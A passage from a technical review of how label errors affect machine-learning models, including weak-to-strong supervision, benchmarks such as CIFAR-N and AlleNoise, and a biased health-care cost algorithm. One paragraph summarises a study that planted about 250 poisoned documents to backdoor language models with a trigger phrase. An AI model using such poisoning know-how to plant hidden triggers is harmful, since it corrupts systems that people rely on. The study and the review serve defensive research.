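These results make the paper's main finding less reassuring. Large students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller students, and Burns and colleagues suspect that small models' mistakes are unusually hard for large models to imitate. Future models may be very good at predicting human mistakes, in which case human supervision would resemble the experiment with the revealed answers. Adding random noise to the teacher's labels made them harder to copy, especially early in training, but did not improve the students. The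 ranking argument may explain this, since random flips leave the teacher's rule as the best fit.

### Why programs learn predictable errors

Label errors affect predictions on new examples mainly when the program can learn a rule that predicts the errors. Suppose every long text in a dataset has the opposite of its correct label. Reversing the answer for long texts then reduces the training loss on all of them, and the program will do the same for new long texts. Random flips follow no rule, so the program can fit them only by memorising individual examples.

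Networks usually fit false labels late in training. In *Planning to Learn* (2026), researchers trained a network on handwritten digits after flipping 30% of the labels at random. On the mislabelled examples, the probability the network assigned to the false label first fell, then rose for the rest of training.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, derived an exact version of this argument for linear students and squared loss. Let f be the true function and e the teacher's error, so that the student learns from f + e. The student finds the closest function that it can represent. Write P for the operation that keeps the part of a function that the student can represent, Q for the one that keeps the rest, and ‖·‖² for the mean square. Then

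teacher's error = ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qe‖²,

student's error = ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qf‖².

The student reproduces only the part of the teacher's error that it can represent, but it also misses any part of the truth that it cannot represent. It is more accurate than the teacher when the error it drops, ‖Qe‖², is larger than the truth it misses, ‖Qf‖². In the linear-probe experiment, the student could represent everything the teacher could, so the two terms are equal and the formula predicts no improvement.

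Teachers with the same average error can produce students with very different average errors. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the teachers' mean squared error is 5 in two cases, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

Unlabelled data are not always enough to tell whether a student is better than its teacher. Let u, z and v be independent features that are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The teacher predicts 2u + z + v, and the student, which can use only u and z, learns 2u + z. If the truth is ½u + v, the teacher's mean squared error is 3.25 and the student's is 4.25. If the truth is −½u − v, the teacher's error is 11.25 and the student's is 8.25. The examples and the teacher's labels are the same in both cases, so clean labels are needed to distinguish them.

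Other theoretical work reaches similar conclusions in different models. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights. If the teacher's penalty is too small, the teacher fits some of the random noise in its training data, and a student with a suitable penalty can often remove part of that noise. If the teacher's penalty is at or above the optimum, no student of this type can outperform the teacher. They also showed that a pre-trained student can learn the easy parts of a task from its teacher and keep its own knowledge of the harder parts. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026), the student copies the teacher's simpler components, while the student's other components hardly change from their starting values. *The Capabilities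 and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) warns that a student trained for too long overfits the teacher's labels. This matches the rise and fall that Burns and colleagues observed.

If errors that the student can easily imitate do the most harm, a teacher that resembles its student should be less useful. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tested this on 12 pairs of open models and 15 of the original language tasks. According to Li and Cai's summary, the gains depended on both the teacher's accuracy and how well the two models complemented each other.

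### Random and patterned errors at the same rate

In most experiments outside the teacher–student setting, patterned errors do more damage than random ones. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), a text classifier reached 86.9% accuracy with clean labels. Changing 20% of the labels to random other options lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, while changing them instead to the option most easily confused with the correct one lowered it by 7.4 points. For a simpler classifier based on word frequencies, the losses were 6.9 and 10.1 points. The main classifier was trained only once per condition, but the gap between the two kinds of error was more than three points for both classifiers.

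The gap can be much larger near a tipping point. Oyen and colleagues calculated that if the errors in each class are spread evenly over s wrong classes, accuracy collapses at an error rate of about

s / (s + 1).

With ten classes, the right label stays the most common one in each class until the error rate reaches 90% if the errors are spread evenly, but only until 50% if all the errors in a class name the same wrong class. Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with half of the labels wrong. The network classified 85.35% of clean test images correctly when the wrong labels were random, and 40.72% when each class had one fixed wrong label. With fixed wrong labels, the training labels for each class were split evenly between the right class and one wrong class, so even a perfect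 learner could only have guessed between the two.

Both experiments used class-dependent errors. *AndroTruth* (2025) compared such errors with real ones. It assigned Android malware to families using expert reports, then examined labels from three other sources, including the antivirus company Kaspersky. For each source, it trained classifiers on the correct labels, the source's own labels, and two artificial sets with the source's error rate, one with random errors and one that reproduced how often the source confused each family with each other family. The second artificial set did more harm than the first, particularly when every family counted equally, and the source's own labels did considerably more harm than either. Much of the harm from the real errors therefore came from something other than how often families were confused with each other, possibly a tendency to concentrate on certain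 examples within a family.

A model's own mistakes can also be worse than random ones. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) studied a model that learned to add numbers of up to 10 digits and then trained on its own answers to longer problems. Replacing some correct answers with random numbers did little harm. But with the same amount of data and training, the model's own answers produced a worse model than a mixture of correct and random answers of similar accuracy.

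However, patterned errors are not always worse than random ones. In *From Theory to Decision Rule*, Xu, James and Ryu (2026) used BiomedCLIP, a medical image model, to label three image collections. They trained smaller models on those labels and, for comparison, on labels with random errors at the same rate. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

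| Images | AUC with BiomedCLIP's errors, compared with random errors |
|---|---|
| Tissue samples | 0.09 to 0.11 lower |
| Skin lesions | 0.08 to 0.20 lower |
| Chest X-rays | 0.03 to 0.04 higher |

The chest X-rays had 15 labels, and BiomedCLIP could only roughly separate normal from abnormal images. That distinction helps predict many diseases, so its labels, though often wrong, were still more useful than labels with random errors. The average also hid a failure on the label "no finding", where BiomedCLIP had an AUC of 0.284, worse than guessing, so training on that label pushed the smaller models toward wrong predictions.

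Xu and colleagues also asked when such labels are worth adding to a small set of expert labels. If errors are random and independent, adding noisy labels always helps, and each is worth a fixed fraction of an expert label. By their formula for two equally common classes, the fraction is about 28% at an error rate of 20% and 3% at 40%. Labels from a model with systematic errors instead move the student's accuracy towards that of the labelling model, so they help only while a student trained on the expert labels alone would be worse than that model. In the experiments, they stopped helping at about 100 expert labels for tissue samples, 20 to 50 for skin lesions and 250 to 500 for chest X-rays. With more expert labels than that, adding BiomedCLIP's labels reduced the AUC by as much as 0.14.

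Uncertainty sampling, an active learning method, requests labels for the examples a program finds hardest, so it should perform worse if annotators make most of their mistakes on those examples. *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (2026) compared random errors with errors that were more common on difficult examples, at average rates of up to 30%. Difficulty-dependent errors reduced the advantage of uncertainty sampling over random sampling in some conditions. However, no difference was statistically significant on one of the three datasets, and the authors rejected the hypothesis that these errors reduce the advantage in general. The probability of error on each example was bounded, as under Massart noise, which may have limited the harm.

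### Errors near and far from the class boundary

People often mislabel examples close to the boundary between two classes, but errors far from it can do more harm. Oyen and colleagues tested both patterns on their artificial data, training a small neural network on 100 points per class. In one pattern, the points closest to a boundary were the most likely to be mislabeled. In the other, the points farthest from any boundary were the most likely to be mislabeled, and they were given the most plausible wrong class. Errors far from the boundaries substantially reduced accuracy on clean test data, even at error rates of 10% and 20%.

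A wrong label close to the boundary between two classes moves it only a little, because the classes are already mixed there. A group of wrong labels deep inside a class can create a boundary where there should be none. How much this matters depends on whether the program is flexible enough to reproduce the errors, as the neural network and the radar program with two cut-offs were.

The effect was much weaker on photographs. For CIFAR-10, Oyen and colleagues used a measure of visual similarity to decide which images to mislabel, and compared these feature-dependent errors with class-dependent ones. They tested four methods designed for noisy labels, with errors that went to one, two or five similar classes. Averaged over these conditions, accuracy was 88.5% with class-dependent errors and 88.2% with feature-dependent errors at a 20% error rate, and 78.3% and 77.3% at 40%. A large gap appeared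 only in some conditions at higher rates, such as 60% errors spread over two similar classes, where the averages were 55.9% and 44.8%. These results suggest that a feature-dependent pattern is not especially harmful in itself. They do not contradict the earlier result, because the pattern based on similarity was not the worst case from the artificial data.

### Selecting examples with a small loss

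Several popular methods try to find wrong labels during training. They rely on the observation that networks learn correct labels before they memorise wrong ones, so early in training the loss is usually small on correctly labelled examples and large on mislabelled ones.

Co-Teaching trains two networks together. In each batch, each network selects the examples on which its own loss is smallest, and the other network trains on them. This makes each network less likely to reinforce its own mistakes. DivideMix fits two bell curves to the losses of all examples, one for labels that are probably correct and one for labels that are probably wrong. It then discards the labels that are probably wrong but keeps their images as unlabelled data.

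Both methods need wrong labels to be harder to fit than correct ones. Scans from the new machine in the first X-ray archive break this condition because 60% of their labels are wrong, compared with 10% for ordinary scans. Suppose a network has learned these frequencies. Its loss on a label is −ln p, where p is the probability it gives that label.

| Label | Share of all scans | Loss |
|---|---|---|
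| Ordinary scan, correct | 81% | 0.11 |
| Ordinary scan, wrong | 9% | 2.30 |
| New machine, correct | 4% | 0.92 |
| New machine, wrong | 6% | 0.51 |

If the learner is given the 15% label error rate and discards the 15% of labels with the largest loss, it removes all the wrong labels on ordinary scans, but also every correct label from the new machine. The overall error rate falls from 15% to about 5%, but all the remaining labels for the new machine are wrong. If the flip rate on that machine were 40%, which Massart noise allows, its wrong labels would have a larger loss than its correct ones, and the selection would remove the wrong labels first.

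Small-loss selection often works well in practice. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes a program that separates real astronomical events from image artefacts. When the researchers raised the share of wrong labels to 35%, the accuracy of standard training fell from about 91% to 81%, while the better version of Co-Teaching stayed at 87% or higher. On the skin images of Xu and colleagues, Co-Teaching and a noise-resistant loss offset much of the harm from BiomedCLIP's labels, but did not change the point at which those labels became harmful.

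*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* provides a harder test. It damaged images and table entries in controlled ways, for example with blur, artificial snow or missing values, and used four or five models to classify the damaged examples. The training label came from one of these models, picked at random for each example. The 90 resulting settings (45 for CIFAR-10, 30 for handwritten digits and 15 for census records) had error rates from 6% to 75%.

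Co-Teaching and DivideMix were run on some of the CIFAR-10 settings. The comparison was an older benchmark in which imperfect models label undamaged images. The table gives accuracy on clean test images after training on undamaged images with the wrong labels.

| Source of the labels | Error rate | Plain training | Co-Teaching | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect models | 10.8% | 84.4% | 85.6% | 69.2% |
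| Images with light frost | 10.1% | 85.0% | 86.8% | 71.9% |
| Imperfect models | 19.4% | 79.1% | 82.3% | 68.8% |
| Images with moderate snow | 19.4% | 78.9% | 84.3% | 67.6% |
| Imperfect models | 47.8% | 63.3% | 65.8% | 57.8% |
| Images with very low contrast | 47.3% | 59.1% | 42.8% | 45.2% |
| Images with moderate pixel noise | 49.2% | 60.6% | 44.9% | 45.8% |

The source of the errors made little difference at low and medium error rates. At rates near 50%, Co-Teaching did slightly better than plain training with the older benchmark but about 16 points worse with labels from damaged images. DivideMix's poor results cannot be entirely due to the pattern of errors, because it was already about 15 points behind plain training at the lowest error rate.

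The paper gives two reasons for the failure. First, a wrong label can be plausible for a damaged image, since a dog at low contrast may look like a black cat. When the networks trained on the low-contrast images themselves, Co-Teaching's accuracy was 22.1%, compared with 51.4% for plain training. Second, the damage made the models give the same answer to many different images. With pixel noise, the share of images labelled "frog" rose by 22 percentage points, and only 24% of the images with this label were frogs. In the older benchmark, the largest such increase was 8 points. The second reason seems more important for pixel noise, because Co-Teaching did equally badly on damaged and undamaged images.

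Co-Teaching still failed when the data excluded every image that at least one model had misclassified before the image was damaged, so images that were ambiguous from the start did not cause the failure. However, another set of models might tend to predict different classes, and people would probably label badly damaged images differently.

### Errors outside a group that affect the group

Wrong labels can harm predictions for people whose own labels are all correct, as Chen and colleagues showed while testing FilterTron, their algorithm for Massart noise. They first used artificial points on a plane, half from a round cloud and half from a long, flat one. The correct label depended only on horizontal position. When every label had the same chance of being wrong, FilterTron, logistic regression and a method that minimises the LeakyReLU loss performed about equally well. They then flipped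 labels only among points above a certain height. Although fewer labels were now wrong, logistic regression and the LeakyReLU method did much worse than FilterTron, because the uneven errors made height look informative.

The second experiment used census records of 48,842 people, 23.9% of whom earned more than $50,000 a year. The task was to predict whether someone earned more than that amount. Chen and colleagues chose a target group (African Americans, women or immigrants) and left its labels correct. They flipped everyone else's labels with a probability of up to 40%.

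In the correct data, 12.5% of African Americans and about 25% of other people had a high income. Because most people outside the group had low incomes, flipping 40% of their labels changed more labels from low to high than from high to low, and the share labeled high-income rose to about 45%. Being African American then looked like much stronger evidence of a low income than it was.

As the error rate rose, logistic regression and the LeakyReLU method recognised fewer of the group's high earners. FilterTron and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, recognised noticeably more of them. All the methods had very similar overall accuracy, so comparing averages would not have revealed the problem. Overall accuracy was measured on noisy test labels, but the target group's results were measured on clean ones, because its labels never changed.

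Removing the demographic information did not reliably help. When Chen and colleagues deleted the data on race, the LeakyReLU method no longer failed, but logistic regression still missed many more high-earning African Americans as the error rate rose. Other features can partly reveal which group a person belongs to.

### The share and the number of bad examples

These experiments hold the share of wrong labels fixed, but even a high share of random errors can be harmless when there is enough correct data. Peng and Jin trained image classifiers with half of the labels randomly wrong, but with as much correct data as in an error-free run. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, accuracy fell from 62.3% to 50.8%. On the full collection of 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, accuracy rose slightly, from 73.8% to 74.8%, which they attribute to the longer training.

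In a study that Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute published in October 2025, more clean data did not give the same protection against deliberate errors. The researchers trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. They added documents to each training set that were designed to make the model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. About 250 of these documents were enough at every model size, even though the largest model learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

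A likely explanation is that clean text almost never contains the trigger phrase, so it provides almost no counterexamples to the bad documents. The bad documents were a tiny share of the whole dataset but nearly all of the examples containing the phrase. A limit on the share of bad data would therefore protect a large model less than a small one, because the same percentage of a larger training set allows many more bad documents. The study tested only a simple, mostly harmless behaviour, and the researchers left open whether a fixed number of bad documents would also be enough for more complex behaviours or much larger models.

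## Datasets labelled by human annotators

Researchers can study real annotation errors by taking a dataset with trusted labels and paying new people to label it again. They then train models on the new labels and test them on examples with the trusted ones. In ordinary human-labelled data the errors are also real, but nobody knows which labels are wrong. Experiments with injected errors do have correct labels to test against, but the researcher decides where the errors go.

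### Collecting new labels for old images

In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) collected new labels from human annotators for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have ten and a hundred classes. Each dataset has 50,000 training photographs and 10,000 test photographs, all 32 pixels wide. The datasets' creators had searched the web for the name of each class, and students had removed images that did not fit. Wei and colleagues treat the original labels as correct.

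For the new dataset, CIFAR-10N, 747 workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled the training images in groups of ten. They earned three cents a group plus bonuses and took 47 seconds per group on average. Three different workers labelled each image. Wei and colleagues did not check answers against the original labels, and they blocked only workers who answered in fixed patterns. They combined the answers into five sets of labels:

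| Label set | Label for each image | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate | The majority vote, or a random pick if all three workers disagree | 9.0% |
| Random 1, 2 and 3 | The first, second or third worker's answer | 17.2%, 18.1% and 17.6% |
| Worst | A wrong answer if any worker gave one, otherwise the correct label | 40.2% |

The "worst" set contains more errors than ordinary annotation would produce, because Wei and colleagues used the correct labels to pick out the mistakes. Suppose each of the three workers labelling an image has an independent 30% chance of mislabelling it. The image then has a wrong label in the "worst" set with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If that chance is above about 21% for each worker, the image's label in this set is more likely wrong than right, even if most workers would label it correctly.

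For CIFAR-100N, one worker labelled each image, first choosing one of 20 broad groups and then a class within it. The workers chose the wrong class for 40.2% of the images and the wrong group for 25.6%. The class error rate almost equals that of the "worst" set, even though CIFAR-100N uses every worker's answer without selection.

In most CIFAR-100N classes, the mislabelled images mainly have the labels of a few similar classes. For example, about 20% of the snake and worm images have the other animal's label, and for pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the most common label is wrong. Wei and colleagues confirmed with a statistical test that the errors depend on the image as well as its class.

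Working conditions affect the error rate too. For the earlier CIFAR-10H dataset, about 50 people labelled each CIFAR-10 test image. They had no time limit, and the researchers removed anyone who scored below 75% on easy images. About 5% of those labels are wrong, compared with about 18% for a single worker in CIFAR-10N. Within CIFAR-10N, the second workers' error rate ranged from 13% to 28% across batches of images, and Wei and colleagues suspect that some batches had more careless workers. Some of the human errors may therefore be close to random.

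### Human and synthetic errors with the same transition matrix

To measure the effect of which images within a class are mislabelled, Wei and colleagues calculated the transition matrix of each human label set and used it to draw synthetic labels for the same images. The same share of trucks is labelled "automobile" in both versions. These trucks are a random sample in the synthetic version, while in the human version they are more likely to be trucks that look like cars.

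They then trained the same type of network on both versions, five times for each method. The table gives accuracy on test images with correct labels after training on the "worst" set or its synthetic counterpart. Loss correction here means training with an estimated transition matrix.

| Method | Human errors | Synthetic errors | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 77.7% | 86.7% | 9.0 |
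| Loss correction | 79.8% | 86.9% | 7.1 |
| Co-Teaching | 83.8% | 85.7% | 1.9 |
| DivideMix | 92.6% | 93.6% | 1.0 |
| Early-learning regularisation | 83.6% | 81.9% | −1.6 |

The paper's summary gives a 0.3-point difference for DivideMix, but its detailed results show that this figure is for the third workers' labels.

The difference for standard training appears in the aggregate set as well as the "worst" set. Accuracy fell from 92.9% with correct labels to 87.8% with the aggregate labels, only 9% of which are wrong. That drop is almost as large as the one caused by synthetic errors at a rate of 40%.

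Human errors do more harm to standard training because the network can partly predict them from the image, so it repeats them on new images. In line with this, Wei and colleagues found that networks more readily became highly confident in wrong answers when trained on human labels.

Loss correction does not solve this problem, because the transition matrix is the same in both versions and contains no information about which trucks look like cars. The synthetic errors were class-dependent, as loss correction assumes, yet it improved on standard training by only 0.2 points. There was probably little to correct, since the right label was still the most common one in most classes.

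Co-Teaching and DivideMix favour examples with a small loss, so they should fail if human errors are as easy to fit as correct labels. Most human errors are evidently harder to fit, at least early in training. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained image model on the "worst" labels and checked 5,000 training images, of which 39.4% had a wrong label. After two passes through the data, the model's predictions differed from 39.5% of the labels. After 40 passes, they differed from only 0.6%, because the model had also fitted the errors.

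DivideMix also has advantages that have little to do with errors. It trains two networks and blends images to create additional examples, and with correct labels it reached 95.4% accuracy, 2.5 points more than standard training. Although its accuracy was high here, it did worse than standard training on labels from damaged images, even at an error rate of 10%. The method's setup may therefore matter as much as the errors.

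### Early-learning regularisation

Early-learning regularisation tries to preserve what a network learns before it starts to memorise wrong labels. The online marketplace Allegro explains the method in a blog post, Allegro's *Trust no one, not even your training data!*. For each training example, the method keeps a running average t of the probabilities p that the network has assigned to the classes so far:

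new t = β × old t + (1 − β) × p,

where β, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the average changes. It then adds a term to the usual loss:

loss = cross-entropy + (λ/n) × Σ ln(1 − p·t).

The sum runs over the n examples, and p·t is the sum over the classes of p times t. This product is largest when the network is confident in the same class as before. The added term is then strongly negative, so keeping the earlier prediction lowers the loss.

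For example, suppose a truck is labelled "automobile" and the network's average prediction so far is 90% truck and 10% automobile. With λ = 3, keeping this prediction gives a loss of 2.30 − 5.14 = −2.84, and switching to 90% automobile gives 0.11 − 0.60 = −0.49, so the loss is lower if the network ignores the label. With λ = 1, keeping the prediction gives 0.59 and switching gives −0.09, so the loss is lower if the network accepts the label.

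Early-learning regularisation helps only when the network's early answers are correct. If a truck looks so much like a car that the network calls it a car from the start, the added term reinforces the mistake. Surprisingly, the method still did better on CIFAR-10 with human errors than with synthetic ones, mainly because it did badly with the synthetic ones. With synthetic errors, it was the least accurate of 18 methods and almost five points below standard training. With human errors, it beat standard training by about six points but was still slightly behind Co-Teaching. These results are therefore weak evidence that the method suits human errors especially well. On CIFAR-100, however, it did about one point better with synthetic errors.

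### The smaller difference on CIFAR-100

On CIFAR-100, the source of the errors hardly affected the accuracy of any of these methods. Accuracy was higher with synthetic errors by 1.2 points for standard training and 0.7 for DivideMix, while loss correction and Co-Teaching did slightly better with human errors. These differences were about as large as the variation between runs of the same method.

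Wei and colleagues do not explain why the difference shrinks. One likely reason is that a transition matrix for 100 classes captures more of the human error pattern. It contains 9,900 error rates, compared with 90 for ten classes, and each class covers a narrower range of images. If most streetcars have a wrong label in the human data, most also have one in the synthetic version, which may then miss little of the human pattern. The statistical test is consistent with this explanation, since it found no clear dependence on the image in about half of the 100 classes.

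CIFAR-100N has no "worst" selection, which could also contribute. This is probably not the main reason, because standard training on CIFAR-10 showed a difference of four to six points even with the majority vote and the individual workers' labels.

### A linear classifier that ignores the errors

Zhu and colleagues, whose theorems support ignoring the noise, also tested this strategy on CIFAR-N. They extracted features from each image with DINOv2, an image model trained on photographs without labels, and fitted a logistic regression to the human labels as if they were all correct. Since the features do not depend on the human labels, label errors can affect only the last, simple step.

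This method had the highest accuracy on five of the six label sets compared, including 98.7% on the aggregate set. On CIFAR-100N it reached 83.2%, more than nine points above ProMix, the best earlier method in the comparison. ProMix, which selects examples with a small loss, was more accurate on the "worst" set.

Much of this success comes from the features. The table shows the same linear classifier with four kinds of features.

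| Features | CIFAR-10, correct labels | CIFAR-10N "worst" | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 41.4% | 38.4% | 16.6% |
| Network trained on labelled ImageNet photographs | 90.2% | 85.3% | 62.9% |
| Network trained on CIFAR images without labels | 92.5% | 87.8% | 58.0% |
| DINOv2 | 99.3% | 95.7% | 83.2% |
| ProMix, for comparison | – | 96.3% | 73.8% |

The linear classifier would have been well behind ProMix with any features other than DINOv2's. But it loses only three to five points to human errors on the "worst" set whatever the features, so it is fairly robust even when the features are poor.

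Flexible models lost this robustness. With a smaller version of DINOv2, the linear classifier scored 91.1% on the "worst" set. When Zhu and colleagues continued training the whole network on the same labels, accuracy fell to 67.4%. With correct labels, the extra training raised accuracy from 96.1% to 98.2%. The fixed features protect the classifier mainly by preventing it from fitting many of the wrong labels.

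The pattern of errors still matters with good features. At an error rate of 40%, the full DINOv2 classifier lost 0.2 points when the errors were random and 3.5 points on the "worst" set. Zhu and colleagues also generated synthetic errors that depended on the image. With these errors, accuracy was 93.4% at a rate of 40% and 74.7% at 50%, whereas random errors in half of the labels had almost no effect.

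In their theory, the lasting damage comes from cases where the best classifiers for clean and noisy labels disagree. They estimated that such cases make up at most 4% of the data for the "worst" set, which would explain why so many wrong labels do so little harm. But they made this estimate by comparing two linear classifiers, one trained on correct labels and one on noisy labels, so it adds little to the fact that the two classifiers have similar accuracy.

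Zhu and colleagues also tried the sigmoid loss on these features. It is one of the losses that tolerate uniform label flips. It was more accurate than ordinary logistic regression, which ignores the label errors, on all five CIFAR-10N sets, and it reached 96.7% on the "worst" set, ahead of ProMix. On CIFAR-100N it was about one percentage point less accurate than logistic regression.

A later method, *XMix* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026), also passed the original result on the "worst" set, reaching 96.4%, but it reached only 74.2% on CIFAR-100N, nine points below the linear classifier. XMix uses DINOv2 to find images that resemble each other. If ProMix treats an image's label as correct, XMix also treats the same label as correct on similar images. The paper does not compare XMix with the linear classifier directly, and the two use DINOv2 differently, since XMix trains its own smaller networks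 and needs DINOv2 only to find similar images.

Better loss functions have not closed the gap for networks that learn their own features. *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) compares nine losses and related methods on CIFAR-100N, and reports test accuracy of 55.5% for standard training and 62.2% for the best method. These figures are slightly optimistic because each is the highest test accuracy reached during training.

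### Web images and product titles

Web image datasets are larger, but most lack correct labels for their training images, so researchers have to estimate the error rate from a sample. For the clothing dataset Clothing1M, the estimate is about 38%. Researchers can still rank methods on a clean test set. On a subset of WebVision, a collection of web photographs with about 20% wrong labels, XMix scored 80.2%, below the 81.6% of an earlier method. But without correct training labels, researchers cannot make a synthetic version with the same transition matrix, so they cannot use these scores to measure how much the pattern of errors matters.

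In 2020 Lu Jiang and colleagues controlled the amount of real label error by building versions of two image datasets with error rates from 0% to 80%. They used wrong labels that people had identified instead of random ones. Wei and colleagues object that this intervention may disturb the natural pattern of errors.

*AlleNoise* (Rączkowska, Osowska-Kurczab et al., 2024) is a text dataset of 502,310 product titles from Allegro in 5,692 categories. Sellers had listed 15% of the products in the wrong category. The researchers found these through customer complaints and a clean-up by Allegro's experts, who also determined the correct categories. The other 85% are popular products, whose categories experts already check.

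A language model was fine-tuned on the sellers' labels and on several synthetic versions of them with the same error rate. In one version, the errors moved products to neighbouring categories, such as from summer to winter tyres. In another, the errors followed the pattern of a trained classifier's mistakes. The table gives accuracy on correctly labelled test products.

| Training labels | Standard training | Early-learning regularisation | Co-Teaching |
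|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 74.9% | 74.8% | 74.9% |
| Random errors | 72.0% | 72.2% | 72.4% |
| Errors between neighbouring categories | 71.8% | 73.1% | 71.6% |
| Errors based on a classifier's confusions | 70.8% | 72.0% | 70.6% |
| Sellers' errors | 63.7% | 63.7% | 63.3% |

The sellers' errors lowered the accuracy of standard training by 11 points, compared with three or four for the synthetic errors. None of the nine special methods noticeably improved accuracy on the sellers' errors, and three made it significantly worse. Allegro's earlier blog post reported much better results on building products with 20% random errors. All seven methods tested there helped, and the best raised accuracy from 85.3% to 89.5%, close to the 90.3% achieved with correct labels.

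The models also learned to repeat the sellers' mistakes. On mislabelled products outside the training data, they predicted the seller's wrong category up to 70% of the time, compared with at most 8% with synthetic errors.

This comparison differs from the one on CIFAR-N because none of the synthetic versions used the sellers' own transition matrix. The sellers' errors are concentrated in certain categories. For example, sellers often list safety shoes under more general types of shoe, which leaves few safety shoes correctly labelled. In many categories more than half of the labels are wrong, which almost never happens in the synthetic versions. Class-dependent errors with the sellers' real rates might therefore have caused much of the same damage.

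The way Rączkowska and colleagues selected products could also make the errors easier to predict. They took correctly labelled products from the most popular listings, and mislabelled ones from complaints and clean-ups. If less popular products have different kinds of titles, a model could use the titles to learn which labels are wrong.

### Ambiguous images and disputed labels

The human errors that are hardest to find after training are often those on which people disagree. Li, Fan and colleagues developed a method for finding wrong labels that a network has already fitted. For each training example, the method calculates how the label would change the network's weights, then compares the pattern of that change, ignoring its size, with the average pattern for each class. It flags the label if another would fit the example better.

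When 20.3% of the labels were randomly wrong, the method flagged 19.4% of the examples. On the first workers' labels in CIFAR-10N, it flagged 11.8% when 16.5% were wrong. Almost all the flagged labels in these tests were wrong, so the shortfall is due to missed errors. On CIFAR-100N, the method found 54% of the errors between broad groups of classes but only 28% of those within a group. On CIFAR-10H, it found 39% of the wrong labels on images that at least nine in ten people had labelled correctly, and 11% to 18% of those on other images. Removing the flagged examples and retraining still improved accuracy in all 22 settings with label errors, including food photographs with labels from the web, by 11.5 points on average.

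It is sometimes unclear whether the annotator made a mistake. Several CIFAR-100 photographs show a man holding a flatfish. The official label is "flatfish", because the dataset's creators started with a class name and looked for matching images. Many of the new workers chose "man", which is also correct. Wei and colleagues count this as an error but note that a non-negligible number of images contain more than one of the classes. A model that learns to answer "man" loses accuracy on similar test images, although it has only learned a different convention.

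CIFAR-10 has fewer such overlaps, since its ten classes exclude one another. But all three workers gave the same label on 60.27% of the images and all matched the official label on only 59.79%, so they agreed on a different label for about 240 images. Some of those official labels may be mistaken, but 240 images are less than half a percent of the training set, far too few to explain the nine-point difference between human and synthetic errors.

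The problem is larger for products. Allegro's category tree changes over time, contains several similar categories and sometimes has no suitable category for an item. The "correct" category is then partly a decision by the company's experts, and a seller who chose a different one may have had good reasons.

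## Deployed systems with errors that differ between groups

Organisations that deploy a system seldom have trusted labels to test it against. To find a systematic error, researchers need a second measurement of the same people that doesn't share the error. In two medical cases, they had such a measurement. They could check an algorithm trained on costs against health records, and a device that measures oxygen through the skin against blood tests.

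### Health-care costs as a label for medical need

American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, such tools assess about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, October 2019) examined one of the most widely used.

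The algorithm uses a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict total medical costs in the following year. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of the score and asked family doctors to consider those above the 55th. The error comes from using cost as the label for need. Even if the cost records are accurate, hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients.

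Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. They grouped patients by score and counted the chronic illnesses that were active in the year the score was meant to predict. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients averaged 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney function than white patients with the same score.

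The algorithm looked fair when measured against its own label, cost, because Black and white patients with similar scores had similar costs. At the median score, care cost $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, it cost $35,541 and $34,059. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients. Suggested reasons include difficulty in getting to appointments, lower trust in doctors and discrimination.

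The illness count is also an imperfect label because it comes from medical records, which omit undiagnosed illnesses. If Black patients have less access to care, the true gap may be larger than the measured one.

To test the effect of the label, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The table describes the patients that each model placed at or above the 97th percentile of risk.

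| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The paper's summary gives a larger increase, from 17.7% to 46.5%, but this comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used each patient's actual illnesses, which no model could know in advance.

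The algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. Using a label that combined health with cost, while keeping the same inputs and training process, reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Doctors made the final enrolment decisions but corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted illnesses at each score would have made it 26.9%.

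### Pulse oximeters and skin tone

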